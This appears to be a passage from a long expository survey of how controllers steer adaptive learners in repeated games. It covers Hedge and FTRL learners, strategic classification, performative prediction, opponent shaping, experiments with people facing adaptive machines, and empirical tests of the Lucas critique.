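The kicker follows a simple plan of alternating. In *The Optimal Strategy against Hedge Algorithm in Repeated Games*, Xinxiang Guo and Yifen Mu, who also co-wrote the study of machines with limited memory, work out the best plan for two-by-two games in which the learner loses whatever the controller gains. One of their examples has these payoffs for the controller.

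| | Controller plays A | Controller plays B |
|---|---|---|
| Learner plays its first action | 1 | 0 |
| Learner plays its second action | −1 | 3 |

The state is the lead of the learner's first action over its second. The lead falls by 2 each time the controller plays A and rises by 3 each time it plays B, so it depends only on how many times the controller has played each move. In a game of 700 rounds, the controller can play 2^700 sequences of moves, but these pass through only 245,350 combinations of round and state. The combinations form a triangular graph with two arrows leaving each point. Each arrow's length is the controller's expected payoff from that move, and the best plan is the longest path from the top of the triangle to the bottom.

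A controller that takes the best payoff available in each round soon falls into a cycle. Over one cycle the lead must return to its starting value, which takes three A's (−6) for every two B's (+6), so the cycle has five rounds. In general, the period is m/d1 + m/d2, where d1 and d2 are the sizes of the two changes and m is their least common multiple. This greedy controller averages 0.6421 per round, compared with 0.6 in the Nash equilibrium.

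Guo and Mu prove that the best plan has the same period, apart from a short stretch at the end. In their example, it repeats A, B, A, B, A and averages about 0.667. Both controllers use the same moves in the same proportions, but at different points in the state space. The greedy controller lets the learner settle near its equilibrium strategy of playing its first action 80% of the time. The best plan keeps the learner close to even odds, where a given change in the scores moves Hedge's probabilities the most. In the last few rounds, the controller no longer needs to preserve later payoffs, so it plays B repeatedly to profit from the imbalance it has maintained.

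The result requires the payoffs to be rational numbers, since otherwise the lead may never return exactly to an earlier value. The controller must also know the learner's payoffs and learning rate.

### How hard it is to find the best plan

In larger games, the state includes every action's score, and the graph can become enormous. Assos, Dagan and Rajaraman proved in 2025 that planning against Hedge is computationally hard, according to *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* (Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026). Unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt, no polynomial-time algorithm can always come within a certain fixed amount per round of the best plan.

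That proof covered controllers that pick one definite move per round. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis show that the problem remains hard when the controller can randomize its moves, even though randomizing makes the one-round commitment problem easy. They also show that the hardness extends to mean-based learners in general, provided they react quickly enough to differences in the scores.

The proof encodes the well-known hard problem of finding a large set of points in a network, no two of which are linked. For each point, the controller can spend some rounds building up the learner's scores and later collect a reward. If it does this for two linked points, another of the learner's actions becomes attractive and limits the reward. A controller that earns enough has therefore found a large set of unlinked points.

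The proof uses games that grow with the number of rounds, so the result does not contradict the solution for two-by-two games. It also covers only the worst case, so it does not establish how hard typical games are. A controller that aims only for its Stackelberg value can still find the right commitment by linear programming and play it in every round. A strategy that earns more than this value, in games like the one with three actions, may be hard to find.

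In games of pure conflict, planning is easy because the controller can best-respond to the learner's current probabilities in each round. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis show that this greedy strategy does as well as the best plan, to within the learner's regret. In the 700-round example, it gives up about 17 points in total.

### When the controller does not know the learner's starting point

A learner may begin with a bias, as if it had already seen some of the controller's moves. Under fictitious play in the two-by-two game, it then goes Left as long as

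K + (number of Ups) − (number of Downs) ≥ 0

where the controller does not know K. Suppose K is 7.3 and the controller's first guess is 0. It plays Down and expects the learner to go Right from the second round on. The learner keeps going Left, and each wrong prediction makes the controller raise its estimate. After eight Downs, the learner goes Right. The controller now knows that K is at least 7 and less than 8. It doesn't need to know more, because the difference between the two counts is always a whole number, and every K in that range leads to the same moves.

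The same method works whenever the ratio between the learner's two payoff differences (what it gains from Left against Up, and from Right against Down) is rational. The possible values of the sum then lie on an evenly spaced grid. Repeated errors in the same direction move the estimate by at least one grid step, so the controller makes only finitely many errors. If the controller knows that K lies between 0 and 10 and the grid step is 1, it needs at most 12 corrections.

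With an irrational payoff ratio, the controller may never finish narrowing down K. Suppose Left earns the learner √2 instead of 1 against Up. The learner then goes Left when K + √2·(number of Ups) − (number of Downs) is at least zero. With large enough counts, this sum can come arbitrarily close to zero without reaching it. However narrow the controller's range for K, the value at which the learner switches moves may fall inside that range in a later round, and the controller may then predict the wrong move. These errors probably do little harm if they become rare, but the controller can never rule out another.

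This kind of identification is easier than in the ratchet model because K does not depend on how the controller uses its estimate. However, the controller must know the form of the rule. If it knows only that the learner has low regret, it can predict much less. *Learning to Steer Learners in Games* (2025) considers learners that set themselves a regret budget and use it to act against an exploring controller. A learner with a budget of 1,000 over a million rounds could respond misleadingly for the first few hundred rounds and still count as a no-regret learner.

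### Steering the learner to a chosen mix

A controller may care more about what the learner does than about its own payoff in each round. A network operator, for example, might want routing programs to split traffic in a certain way. *A Controllability Perspective on Steering Follow-the-Regularized-Leader Learners in Games* studies when a controller can, through its own moves alone, steer an FTRL learner from any mix of actions to any other. These learners respond only to past payoffs, unlike the agents in the earlier work on controlling Nash equilibria, who responded to the regulator's whole announced path.

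In continuous time, the learner follows

dy/dt = A·u, x = Q(y)

Here u is the controller's mix, A is the table of the learner's payoffs, y is the list of scores, and Q turns scores into probabilities. Adding the same amount to every score does not change the probabilities, so the controller only has to control the differences between the scores. A learner with n actions has n − 1 independent differences.

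The controller can reach every mix in which the learner uses all its actions if and only if two conditions hold:

- Some mix that uses all of the controller's moves makes the learner indifferent between all its actions.
- The controller's moves can change the score differences in n − 1 independent directions, which one can check by computing the rank of a matrix.

The two-by-two game meets the condition. Playing Up and Down with equal probability makes the plant indifferent, and the plant's two actions have only one payoff difference, which the controller can move either way by changing those probabilities. To make a Hedge learner with η = 0.1 go Right 90% of the time, the controller plays Down until Right's cumulative payoff is ahead by about 22, then switches to equal probabilities, which keep the lead constant on average.

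Rock-paper-scissors also passes, since the learner is indifferent when the controller plays each move with equal probability, and the controller's moves push the learner's scores in two independent directions. Changing one payoff can make the game fail. Suppose the learner gets 3 instead of 0 when both sides play scissors. The learner is then indifferent only if the controller plays rock two thirds of the time, scissors one third, and never paper. Playing paper lowers the learner's score for rock relative to the average of its other two scores, while playing rock or scissors leaves that difference unchanged. The controller can therefore lower rock's relative score but can never raise it again.

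A learner in the prisoner's dilemma fails more simply. With Axelrod's payoffs, defecting earns the learner 2 more than cooperating if the controller cooperates and 1 more if the controller defects. No mix of the controller's moves can therefore make the learner indifferent between cooperating and defecting. Defection's lead grows every round, and the controller can only slow that growth by defecting itself.

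With several learners, one controller can sometimes steer more quantities than it has independent inputs. In one of the paper's examples, three learners have two actions each, and the controller has three moves, which give it two independent directions. It can still control all three learners by moving in loops. It shifts the first learner, then the second, then returns the first and then the second to where they started. By the end of the loop the third learner has moved, because its payoffs depend on what the other two were doing along the way. A driver uses the same principle to move a car sideways into a parking space. The paper's conditions for controlling several learners are sufficient but may not be necessary.

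None of this guarantees a profit. In rock-paper-scissors, the controller has to play scissors to make the learner favour rock, and it loses more often as the learner shifts to rock. Deng and colleagues' limit for games of pure conflict still applies, so the controller can win back at most a little more than it lost.

### Steering by payments

A controller that can change a learner's payoffs can make the learner cooperate even in a prisoner's dilemma. An ordinary player usually lacks the authority to change those payoffs, and a controller that has it may have to keep providing the incentive.

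Eshoa and Zomorrodi (2024), in *Precision game engineering through reshaping strategic payoffs*, look for the smallest changes to a payoff table that produce a desired Nash equilibrium. In their prisoner's dilemma, each player gets −1 if both cooperate and −3 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 0 and the cooperator gets −4. They find eight ways to make mutual cooperation an equilibrium and stop mutual defection from being one. One way lowers the lone defector's payoff by 1.01 for both players. Another raises the payoff from mutual cooperation by 1.01 for both. Each also raises one player's payoff from cooperating alone by 1.01, so both change the table by the same amount. Once both players cooperate, the penalties no longer apply, but rewards totaling 2.02 must be supplied in every round.

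When the plant is a learner, the controller's total also includes the rewards or fines it gives while the plant is learning to cooperate. Suppose a Hedge learner with η = 0.1 plays Axelrod's version of the prisoner's dilemma for 1,000 rounds against a controller that always cooperates. A reward of 3 for cooperating and a fine of 3 for defecting both raise cooperation's lead in the learner's scores by 1 per round. The rewards add up to almost 3,000. Once the learner cooperates 99% of the time, a reward of 2 is enough to keep it there, but the total would still be about 2,000. The fines add up to about 22, nearly all of them in the first 50 rounds.

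Total fines are about 3·(ln 2)/η, so a learner that adjusts more slowly pays more. If η is proportional to 1/√T, total fines grow like √T, but the average fine per round goes to zero. Total rewards grow in proportion to T, because defection remains the better action without them.

The controller can also pay little in total rewards if the desired outcome is already an equilibrium. In the earlier example, two robots have to meet at one of two places, where meeting at the first costs each of them 1, meeting at the second costs nothing, and failing to meet costs each of them 2. Suppose they both use Hedge with η = 0.1 and have met at the first place for 1,000 rounds. The controller then offers each a reward of 2 for going to the second. For almost 1,000 more rounds, the robots rarely go there, because the lead that the first place has accumulated falls by only about 1 per round. The controller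 pays little during this time, since it pays only when a robot accepts the offer. Once each robot goes to the second place more than a third of the time, that place is better even without the reward, and the controller can withdraw it after paying about 11 points in total.

### A learner that takes the controller's moves as given

*A Controllability Perspective on Steering Follow-the-Regularized-Leader Learners in Games* points out that an FTRL learner treats its payoffs as coming from an environment it cannot influence. The learner adds up what each action would have earned against the controller's moves, but does not model why the controller made them. All the plans above depend on the learner ignoring this.

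In the earlier example, the controller plays Down 500 times and then Up 500 times. A plant that foresaw this plan would play Right for the first half and Left for the second. It would earn 1 per round instead of about 0.5, and the controller's average payoff would fall from 2.5 to 1.5.

The lack of foresight can also hurt the controller. A patient, foresighted plant cooperates with tit for tat because it expects the controller to punish defection in the next round. A Hedge learner compares cooperation and defection only against the move the controller actually made, and defection has the higher payoff every time. So it learns to defect, the controller defects in return, and both end up with a payoff of 1 per round instead of 3.

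## Who leads when both sides adapt

The plants in the previous section learned from the controller's moves without modelling how it chose them. A plant that also models the controller can partly steer it, so it is no longer obvious which side is in control. That depends largely on which side changes its behaviour more slowly.

In the two-by-two game, let the controller again play Down with probability q, and let the plant respond at once to any change in q. The controller tries a value of q, waits, records its average payoff and tries another. Starting from q = 1, it keeps lowering q until the plant switches to Left, so it settles just above q = 1/2.

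With the speeds reversed, the plant changes its mix once a month and the controller best-responds every day. The controller then always plays Up, and the plant settles on Left, as in the Nash equilibrium.

| Slower side | Controller's payoff | Plant's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Controller | About 2.5 | About 0.5 |
| Plant | 1 | 1 |

Each side does better when it adapts more slowly than the other. This is odd to an engineer, because a furnace controller should react as fast as noise and stability allow, since delay only lets deviations grow. But a strategic plant can rely on the controller's fast reaction when choosing its own actions.

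Slowness alone does not help. A monthly controller that best-responded to the plant's last move would also play Up. Like the leader in Mu and Guo's model, it has to compare its payoffs after the plant has responded, and it also has to try values of q far enough from its current one. At q = 0 it earns 1, and a small step to q = 0.1 lowers this to 0.9, so a controller that takes only small steps will never find the better region above q = 0.5.

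### Strategic classification

*Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* (Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2021) applies this reasoning to decision rules that people try to game. If a bank lends based on credit scores, for example, applicants may sign up for extra credit cards to raise their scores. In earlier work, the bank leads by deploying a model, and the applicants immediately best-respond.

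Zrnic and colleagues argue that the order of play depends on how often each side updates. Suppose a company retrains its spam filter every few hours and spammers change their emails once a week. The spammers gain little by fooling the current filter, because the company will replace it within hours. They do better with emails that cause the company to train a lenient filter, so they lead and the company follows. If the company keeps the same filter for months, the roles reverse. Zrnic and colleagues prove that, when the gap in speed is large enough and both sides learn sensibly, play approaches the Stackelberg equilibrium in which the slower side leads.

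The slower side does not need to know the other's payoff. It can change its model slightly at random, wait for the response, measure its own loss and adjust. But learning this way is slow. When the decision-maker leads, the guaranteed bound on its average excess loss shrinks in inverse proportion to the fourth root of the number of rounds. Halving the bound therefore takes 16 times as many rounds, and each round must be long enough for the other side to adapt.

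Leading is not always an advantage. In games of pure conflict, following is never worse, and in some prediction problems both sides prefer the same order. Suppose a bank predicts how reliably people repay from a score x with an average of zero and a variance of one. The true relation is y = x plus noise, and the bank predicts θ·x. All applicants can raise their scores by up to 2 without becoming more reliable. If they raise them by μ, their predictions rise by θμ, and the bank's loss, apart from the noise, is

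(1 − θ)²/2 + μ²θ²/2

| Leader | Rise in scores (μ) | Bank's weight on the score (θ) | Bank's loss | Applicants' gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank | 2 | 0.2 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Applicants | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

When the bank leads, the applicants take θ as fixed and raise their scores as far as they can. When the applicants lead, they know that the bank will respond with θ = 1/(1 + μ²). Their gain is μ/(1 + μ²), which peaks at μ = 1. Beyond that point, the bank's trust in the score falls proportionally faster than μ rises.

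The example has two weaknesses. First, the bank's model has no constant term, and a bank that could subtract a constant would cancel any rise that all applicants share. Second, the example treats the applicants as one player. A single applicant has almost no effect on the next model, so each would still raise their score by 2, and the bank would end up at θ = 0.2 again. A large group can lead only if its members coordinate. Some ride-sharing drivers have done so by logging off together until the pricing algorithm raised fares, according to a study that Zrnic and colleagues cite.

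Their result for logistic regression, a standard method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes, avoids the first weakness because only people with a negative label change their data. They prove that neither side is worse off when those people lead. In simulations of 50,000 rounds with a manipulation budget of 2, both sides did strictly better with those people leading when 10 or 50 percent of the population had positive labels. At 90 percent, or with a budget of 1, who led made no difference in the long run.

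### Stable and optimal models

Strategic classification is a case of performative prediction, in which deploying a model changes the data it will meet. Juan Perdomo and colleagues, who introduced the term in 2020, distinguished two goals. Let D(θ) be the data that arise once everyone has adapted to model θ. A model is stable if it has the lowest loss on the data that it produces itself:

θ_stable minimises the loss of θ on D(θ_stable)

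A model is optimal if no other model would have a lower loss after people had adapted to that other model:

θ_optimal minimises the loss of θ on D(θ)

Stability and optimality differ only in whether the data change when the modeller considers another θ. In the inflation example, the stable policy is p = 2, with a loss of 8, and the optimal policy is p = 0, with a loss of 4.

Retraining on the latest data can at best find a stable model. Suppose each applicant now pays μ²/2 to raise the score by μ, a cost like the one in Zrnic and colleagues' second set of simulations. Applicants then choose μ = θ. If the true weight is 10 instead of 1, retraining gives

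new θ = 10/(1 + θ²)

The stable model is θ = 2, with a loss of 40, and the optimal one is θ = 1.61, with a loss of 38.6. But a bank that starts at θ = 1 and keeps retraining reaches neither. Its weight goes to 5, then 0.4, then 8.7, and eventually alternates between about 0.1 and 9.9. When the bank puts a high weight on the score, applicants inflate it. The bank then lowers the weight, applicants stop inflating the score, and the bank raises the weight again. Perdomo and colleagues showed that retraining converges if the data respond weakly enough to the model.

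This bank updates its model more slowly than its applicants adapt, so they adjust fully to each model before the next one arrives. The bank still does not lead, because it treats each batch of data as given.

### Slowing down for a patient plant

If a controller learns the plant's payoffs by watching its responses, a patient plant has a reason to respond misleadingly, as the factory manager did in the ratchet model. In *Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents*, Haghtalab, Lykouris and colleagues (2022) calculate how much delay in the controller's reactions removes this incentive.

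Suppose the controller ignores each response for D rounds. The plant's payoff in any round lies between 0 and 1, and it counts a payoff one round later as a fraction γ as much. A misleading response can then affect the plant's payoffs only from D rounds on, and these are worth at most

γ^D + γ^(D+1) + … = γ^D/(1 − γ)

The plant will never sacrifice more than this limit today. For γ = 0.9, a delay of 66 rounds lowers the limit to 0.01. For γ = 0.99, the same reduction takes 917 rounds.

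In the two-by-two game, a plant that goes Left at q = 0.51 loses 0.02 in payoff. With γ = 0.9 and a delay of 66 rounds, the plant will not accept that loss, so the controller can trust its responses unless q is within 0.005 of 0.5. Delay also helps the planner in the ratchet model. With d = 0.9 and k = 0.5, waiting ten extra periods before using each observation would raise output from 0.18b to about 0.71b.

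The controller still has to learn from responses that arrive late and are only nearly honest. It can simply run D copies of a learning algorithm in turn, so that each copy has its answer before its next move, but this can multiply the total loss by D. Haghtalab and colleagues do better in several settings by grouping rounds into batches. For a seller learning what price to charge, the total loss over T rounds grows roughly as √T plus a term proportional to 1/(1 − γ), so the buyer's patience adds to the loss instead of multiplying it. For a defender who spreads guards over n targets against an attacker who does not look ahead, they also found an algorithm that needs a number of trials roughly proportional to n, whereas the earlier bound grew as n³.

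Delaying the controller's use of data works only if the plant expects the controller to keep to the delay. Haghtalab and colleagues assume that the controller commits to its learning algorithm in advance, and they imagine a third party that withholds the data from it during the delay. Without a third party, the controller has the same incentive to use the data early as the planner in the ratchet model.

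### Learning through the other side's learning

When both sides learn at about the same speed, neither has the leader's advantage of watching the other settle. In *Online Learning in Stabilized Linear Dynamical Games with Adversarial Disturbances*, Barakat, Lazarsfeld and colleagues (2025) study N agents that learn while acting on the same linear system. In one version, each agent sees only the state and treats the other agents' inputs as part of the disturbance.

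They prove that each agent's regret over T periods grows at most as N²√T, up to logarithmic factors. If the agents can also see the combined effect of the others' inputs, N² drops to N. These guarantees are strong for such a crude view of the other players, but as in the previous section, regret is calculated with the others' actual inputs held fixed, so bounding it does not stop another agent from leading.

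In opponent shaping, a learner chooses each step partly for its effect on the other side's next step. Jakob Foerster and colleagues published the best-known version in 2018 under the name "learning with opponent-learning awareness". The two-by-two game is simple enough to show the calculation. If the plant goes Right with probability r, the expected payoffs are

controller: 1 + 2r − q

plant: 1 − q − r + 2qr

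An ordinary gradient learner follows the slope of its own payoff. The controller's slope is −1, so it lowers q to zero. The plant's slope is 2q − 1, so it raises r when q is above one half.

A shaping controller knows that the plant will next change r by η(2q − 1), where η is the plant's step size. Raising q by one unit therefore raises the plant's next r by 2η, and each unit of r is worth 2 to the controller. The slope it follows is

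−1 + 4η

If η is above one quarter, the controller moves towards Down, and the incentive to do so grows with the plant's learning speed. Once the plant always goes Right, r can rise no further and the slope returns to −1, so the controller lowers q until the plant starts to go Left some of the time. The controller ends up keeping q near one half and earning close to 2.5. If the plant has already settled on Left, however, a small rise in q has no effect on it, and the controller stays at Up.

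The plant can make the same calculation but gains nothing from it here, because an ordinary controller's slope is −1 whatever the plant does. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, each side can shape the other. Foerster and colleagues found that two shaping learners came to cooperate in a way resembling tit for tat, while ordinary gradient learners mostly defected. Each shaping learner predicted the other's step as if the other were an ordinary learner, although both were shaping.

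### People against adaptive machines

Chasnov, Ratliff and Burden (2023), in *Human adaptation to adaptive machines converges to game-theoretic equilibria*, tested the theory on people in three experiments, each with 20 new participants from an online platform. (The journal *Scientific Reports* published Chasnov and colleagues' work in 2025.) A participant moved a cursor sideways to set a number h and tried to keep a bar on the screen as small as possible. The bar showed the participant's cost, which also depended on a number m that a machine chose and the participant could not see. The costs were

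person: h²/2 + 7m²/30 − hm/3 + 2h/15 − 22m/75 + 12/125

machine: m²/2 + h² − hm

For a fixed m, the person does best at h = m/3 − 2/15. For a fixed h, the machine does best at m = h. Chasnov and colleagues chose the cost functions so that each theory of who leads would predict a different outcome.

| Predicted outcome | h | m | Person's cost | Machine's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | −0.20 | −0.20 | 0.144 | 0.020 |
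| Person leads | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.080 | 0.020 |
| Each side correctly predicts how the other reacts | 0.28 | 0.37 | 0.060 | 0.043 |
| Machine chooses the rule linking m to h | 0 | 0 | 0.096 | 0 |

In the first experiment, the machine used gradient descent, moving m a fraction α of the way towards h at every step. Participants played 14 trials of 40 seconds, two at each of seven speeds. At α = 0 the machine stayed at −0.2, and at α = 1 it copied h immediately. From the slowest speed to the fastest, people's typical choices moved from the Nash equilibrium to the outcome in which the person leads. If they had only followed the slope of their cost at the current m, speed would not have changed where they ended up, so they must have noticed what happened to the bar after the machine reacted.

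The slow machine did not lead, because gradient descent does not account for the person's response. A machine that used its slowness to lead would have settled at m = −0.08. The person's best response would then have been h = −0.16, and the machine's cost would have been 0.016 instead of 0.020.

In the second experiment, the machine modelled the person. It set its action m to L·h, where h was the person's action and L started at 1. They played ten pairs of 20-second trials, and in the second trial of each pair the machine added a constant to m. It divided the change in h by the change in m to estimate how strongly the person reacts, then chose the best L for that reaction. In theory, L rises from 1 to 1.17, 1.26 and 1.30, and approaches 1.35. The machine's rules moved significantly towards this prediction over the ten rounds, but the shift in people's actions was not statistically significant.

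Modelling the person accurately raised the machine's cost to 0.043 in the predicted outcome, more than twice its cost when it just copied h. The machine treated the person's reaction as fixed when choosing L, but that reaction depends on L. The retraining bank made the same mistake with models instead of rules.

The third experiment dropped the model. The machine again played pairs of trials with m = L·h, but now it changed L slightly within each pair, compared its own costs, and moved L in the cheaper direction. A person facing this rule does best at

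h = (22L − 10)/(35L² − 50L + 75)

This falls from 0.2 at L = 1 to zero at L = 5/11, where the machine's cost is also zero. After ten rounds, the machine's cost was not significantly different from this minimum, although L had not quite reached 5/11. The participants had responded well to every rule they faced, yet the machine had led them to the outcome that was best for it and worse for them, without ever estimating what they wanted. The third machine reacted to the cursor as quickly as the second, but it led because it evaluated each rule by the machine's own cost after the person had settled.

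These experiments are good evidence that people optimise against whatever rule is in force, but weaker evidence about people who look ahead. The participants could not see m and had no easy way to learn that the machine was changing its rule from trial to trial. To lead the third machine, a participant would have had to accept a bigger bar for several trials to shift the machine's L. The groups of 20 were also small, and finding no significant difference from a prediction does not prove that the prediction is right.

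In *Effect of Adaptation Rate and Cost Display in a Human-AI Interaction Game*, Isa, Wu and colleagues (2024) repeated the first experiment with cursors that moved in two directions and 30 participants per condition. When the machine adapted faster, play again shifted from the Nash equilibrium towards the outcome in which the person leads, and the person's cost fell. The machine did best at an intermediate speed, probably because its ideal point happened to lie halfway between the two equilibria.

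Another group saw a small map of the costs around their cursor instead of only their current cost, and this moved them back towards the Nash equilibrium. The map showed the cost of each nearby position if the machine stood still, so people could use it to find their best response rather than the leader's choice. Isa and colleagues reproduced the effect of speed by simulating a person who tries a small move in each of two opposite directions, lets the machine react for ten steps, and follows the difference in cost.

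### The regress of mutual modelling

Chasnov and colleagues note that a person could counter the third machine by modeling its rules, just as it modeled the person's. The machine could then model the person at one level higher, and so on without end.

In the two-by-two game, a plant that knows the controller is searching for the best q can refuse to go Right unless q is at least some threshold t. At q = 0.6 with t = 0.75, refusing lowers the plant's payoff by 0.2 per round. But if the plant keeps refusing, the controller finds that its own payoff is highest at q = t.

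| Plant's threshold (t) | Controller's payoff | Plant's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.75 | 2.25 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 2.00 | 1.00 |

The controller can respond with a rule of its own, refusing to raise q above 0.51 however long the plant holds out. A plant that notices this does best to drop its threshold. The side that revises its rule more slowly then gets the outcome it prefers, so the result again depends on relative speed, this time in revising rules.

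One way to end the regress and make prediction possible is to assume an equilibrium, where each side's model of the other is correct and neither has a reason to change. *Model predictive game control for personalized and targeted interactive assistance* describes a controller that estimates what a person is trying to minimise while both adapt. In a tracking task with ten people, the main estimate levelled off within about 15 seconds and dropped quickly when they were told to stop taking part actively. But assuming an equilibrium does not determine who leads, since every row of Chasnov and colleagues' table is an equilibrium of some kind.

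The regress can also stop because one side can't reason any further. Chasnov and colleagues never saw it continue in their experiments, and they suggest limited computing resources, in people and in their machines, as a possible cause. Chasnov's thesis, *Dynamics of Multi-Agent Learning Under Bounded Rationality* (2024), models such limits using differences in speed and guesses about the other side's reactions. On this account, the side that reasons one step further leads, and a controller that misjudges the plant's depth of reasoning may end up following.

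Commitment is the cleanest way to end the regress. If one side cannot change its rule, the other gains nothing by trying to outthink it and can only best-respond. As with announced incentives, this works only if the other side believes the commitment.

### Measuring who leads

The first step is to measure how quickly each side responds to the other. An experimenter can change one side's behaviour, hold it fixed, and record how long the other side takes to settle. If the plant settles well before the controller normally revises its policy, the controller is in a position to lead.

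Once both sides have settled, the leader can usually be identified by checking whether either side could gain from a small change while the other stands still. A follower has nothing to gain from such a change, but a leader usually does and holds back because the other side's response would more than cancel the gain. At q = 0.51 in the two-by-two game, the controller could gain 0.51 by switching to Up before the plant reacts, while the plant has no better move than Right.

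This test can mislead when one side has chosen a rule instead of a move. At the end of Chasnov and colleagues' third experiment, the person could have lowered their cost by moving the cursor if m had stayed fixed, while the machine could not have lowered its cost by changing m. By the test above, the person was leading. The person did lead in moves, since m followed h at once, but the machine had chosen the rule by which m followed. To detect whether the machine leads through its rule, the experimenter has to change the rule, wait for the person to settle, and check whether the machine's next revision depends on its cost before or after the person settled.

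A bank could run a version of this test by retraining its model daily in one region and yearly in another. If the applicants in the earlier example act together and look ahead, they will raise their scores by 1 in the region with daily retraining and by 2 in the region with yearly retraining. If they raise their scores by 2 in both regions, daily retraining has not made them leaders.

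## How people, economies and AI agents respond to a controller

A plant with foresight can change its behaviour as soon as it learns of a new policy, before the policy changes its inputs. Economists have looked for signs of this in national statistics since the 1970s, because the Lucas critique implies that equations fitted under one policy will fail under the next. Researchers who study people or programs can choose the policy themselves, so their tests are more direct.

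### Looking for the Lucas critique in data

Economists usually test the critique by finding a date when policy changed, for example when a central bank began to react more strongly to inflation, and checking whether an equation for private behaviour changed at the same time. If the equation stayed the same, they call the policy variable super exogenous for it, and the critique does not seem to apply.

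Ericsson and Irons (1995), in *The Lucas Critique in Practice*, collected every article in the Social Science Citation Index that cited Lucas's 1976 paper. They found virtually no empirical evidence for the critique. In their own example, the demand for money in Britain, the super exogeneity test also went against the critique. A later meta-analysis, *An empirical critique of the Lucas critique* (2000), found some apparent support in the literature, but that support disappeared once the analysis discounted models with questionable specifications.

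This was awkward for economists, who had rebuilt their models around the critique. Either people looked ahead less than economists had assumed, or the tests failed to detect it when they did.

*Assessing the Lucas Critique in Monetary Policy Models* (Rudebusch, 2002) tried the test on simulated economies whose people know the central bank's rule and expect it to last. After 120 quarters the bank switches to a new rule without warning, and everyone recognises it at once. After another 120 quarters, an imaginary economist fits equations in which output and inflation depend only on past data. The economist knows the date of the switch and uses a Chow test, which compares one equation for the whole period with separate equations for the two halves. When nothing has changed, the test indicates a change about 5 percent of the time.

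The rules come from published estimates of how the Federal Reserve set interest rates. According to one pair of estimates, the Fed eventually raised its interest rate by 0.86 points for each point of expected inflation before mid-1979, and by 2.62 points afterwards. Rudebusch raised these responses to 1.1 and 3.4 because a response below one made his model unstable. The table shows how often the test detects this change in the output equation.

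| How far people look ahead | Change detected | Change detected if interest rates affect output about twice as much |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 5.0% | 6.4% |
| Modestly | 8.8% | 17.7% |
| Strongly | 15.8% | 22.4% |
| Extremely | 7.5% | 11.7% |

People have foresight and act on it in all but the first of these economies, but the test usually fails to detect it. When people had foresight, the median detection rate across three pairs of rules and both equations was 6 percent.

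The main reason is that interest rates have only a small effect on output in the model, so a new interest-rate rule gives people little to respond to. With modest foresight, the coefficient on last quarter's output falls from 1.12 to 1.08. Each estimate has a standard error of 0.09, so the standard error of the difference is about 0.13. A test of that coefficient alone would detect the change about 6 percent of the time. Detecting it 80 percent of the time would take more than 2,000 years of data under each rule.

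Extreme foresight is harder to detect than strong foresight because an economy with extreme foresight returns to normal very quickly after a shock, whichever rule is in force.

Rudebusch concludes that the critique is correct in theory but made little difference for policy changes of the size the Fed has made. He adds that a model that stayed accurate through those changes might still fail under a policy outside historical experience.

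Some of the changes Rudebusch calls modest look larger by another measure. In the economy with strong foresight, the coefficients on past inflation add up to 0.90 under the first rule and 0.73 under the second. If inflation depended only on its value one quarter earlier, with that sum as the coefficient, half of a shock would disappear after about 6.6 quarters under the first rule and 2.2 under the second. But when Rudebusch simulated the full set of equations, he found only small differences in how the economy responded to shocks.

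### Weak effects or weak tests

Rudebusch doubts that weak tests explain the lack of evidence, because the coefficients barely move and the same kind of test finds instability in other models. Others think the tests are too weak. Lindé (2001), in *Testing for the Lucas Critique*, used a different type of simulated economy and found that the super exogeneity test could not detect the critique in small samples. Rudebusch objects that models of that type describe actual economic fluctuations poorly.

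Lubik and Surico (2006), in *The Lucas Critique and the Stability of Empirical Models*, traced a fault in the Chow test to its assumption that the random errors in an equation are equally large before and after the policy change. In their simulated economy, the policy change itself cuts the typical error by more than half, from 1.79 to 0.88 in the output equation and from 1.55 to 0.65 in the inflation equation. The larger errors in the early years then hide the change in the coefficients.

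They corrected for this by scaling each period's data by the size of its errors. Their samples had 82 quarters under the old rule and 61 under the new one, about as many as economists have for the United States.

| Equation | Standard test | Corrected test | Corrected test, 150 quarters under each rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 3% | 17% | 12% |
| Inflation | 9% | 45% | 78% |

Even the corrected test misses the change in the inflation equation more than half the time with a realistic amount of data, and it almost always misses the change in the output equation.

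The two sides also disagree about policy before 1979. Lubik and Surico assume that the Fed at first raised its rate by only 0.4 points per point of inflation, and later by 1.5. A response that weak is consistent with several paths of expectations, and it makes inflation more volatile and persistent. Rudebusch excluded this kind of case when he raised the early response above one. When Lubik and Surico also keep the response above one, raising it from 1.5 to 2.5, their corrected test detects the change in the inflation equation only 23 percent of the time, against 10 percent for the standard test. Much of the dispute therefore depends on how weakly the Fed responded to inflation in the 1970s.

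They also applied both tests to American data from 1960 to 2005. The standard test found no change in the output or inflation equations, but the corrected one found a change in both and in the Fed's rule. The best estimates of the dates are summer 1980 for the Fed's rule, spring 1981 for inflation and spring 1983 for output.

This is good evidence that the economy's behaviour changed at about the same time as the policy, though something else may have contributed. People who recognised and believed the new rule at once would have changed their behaviour immediately. A delay of months or years between the two changes is more consistent with people learning the rule gradually, but estimates of such dates are imprecise.

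Models with explicit foresight have not solved the practical problem, and they can still be wrong about what people foresee. Economists built them so that their parameters, which describe people's preferences and technology, would stay the same when policy changed. Estrella and Fuhrer found that some of these models may be less stable than backward-looking models that fit the data better. Hurtado found that the parameters of a standard model of this type would have shifted markedly after the monetary expansion of the early 1970s, so the model would have behaved much like the old equations linking inflation and unemployment that it was meant to replace.

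When monetary policy changes moderately, an economy can behave much like a rule-following plant, even if everyone in it looks ahead. A central bank planning a similar change may lose little by treating the economy as such a plant.

### Responses before the policy applies

A policy announced before it takes effect provides a sharper test. In May 2004, the Australian government announced a payment of 3,000 Australian dollars for every child born on or after 1 July. The economists Joshua Gans and Andrew Leigh found that births dropped sharply in the last days of June, and that 1 July had more births than any day in the previous thirty years. They estimated that parents and doctors had delayed more than 1,000 births, about a quarter of them by more than two weeks, mainly by rescheduling caesareans and induced labour.

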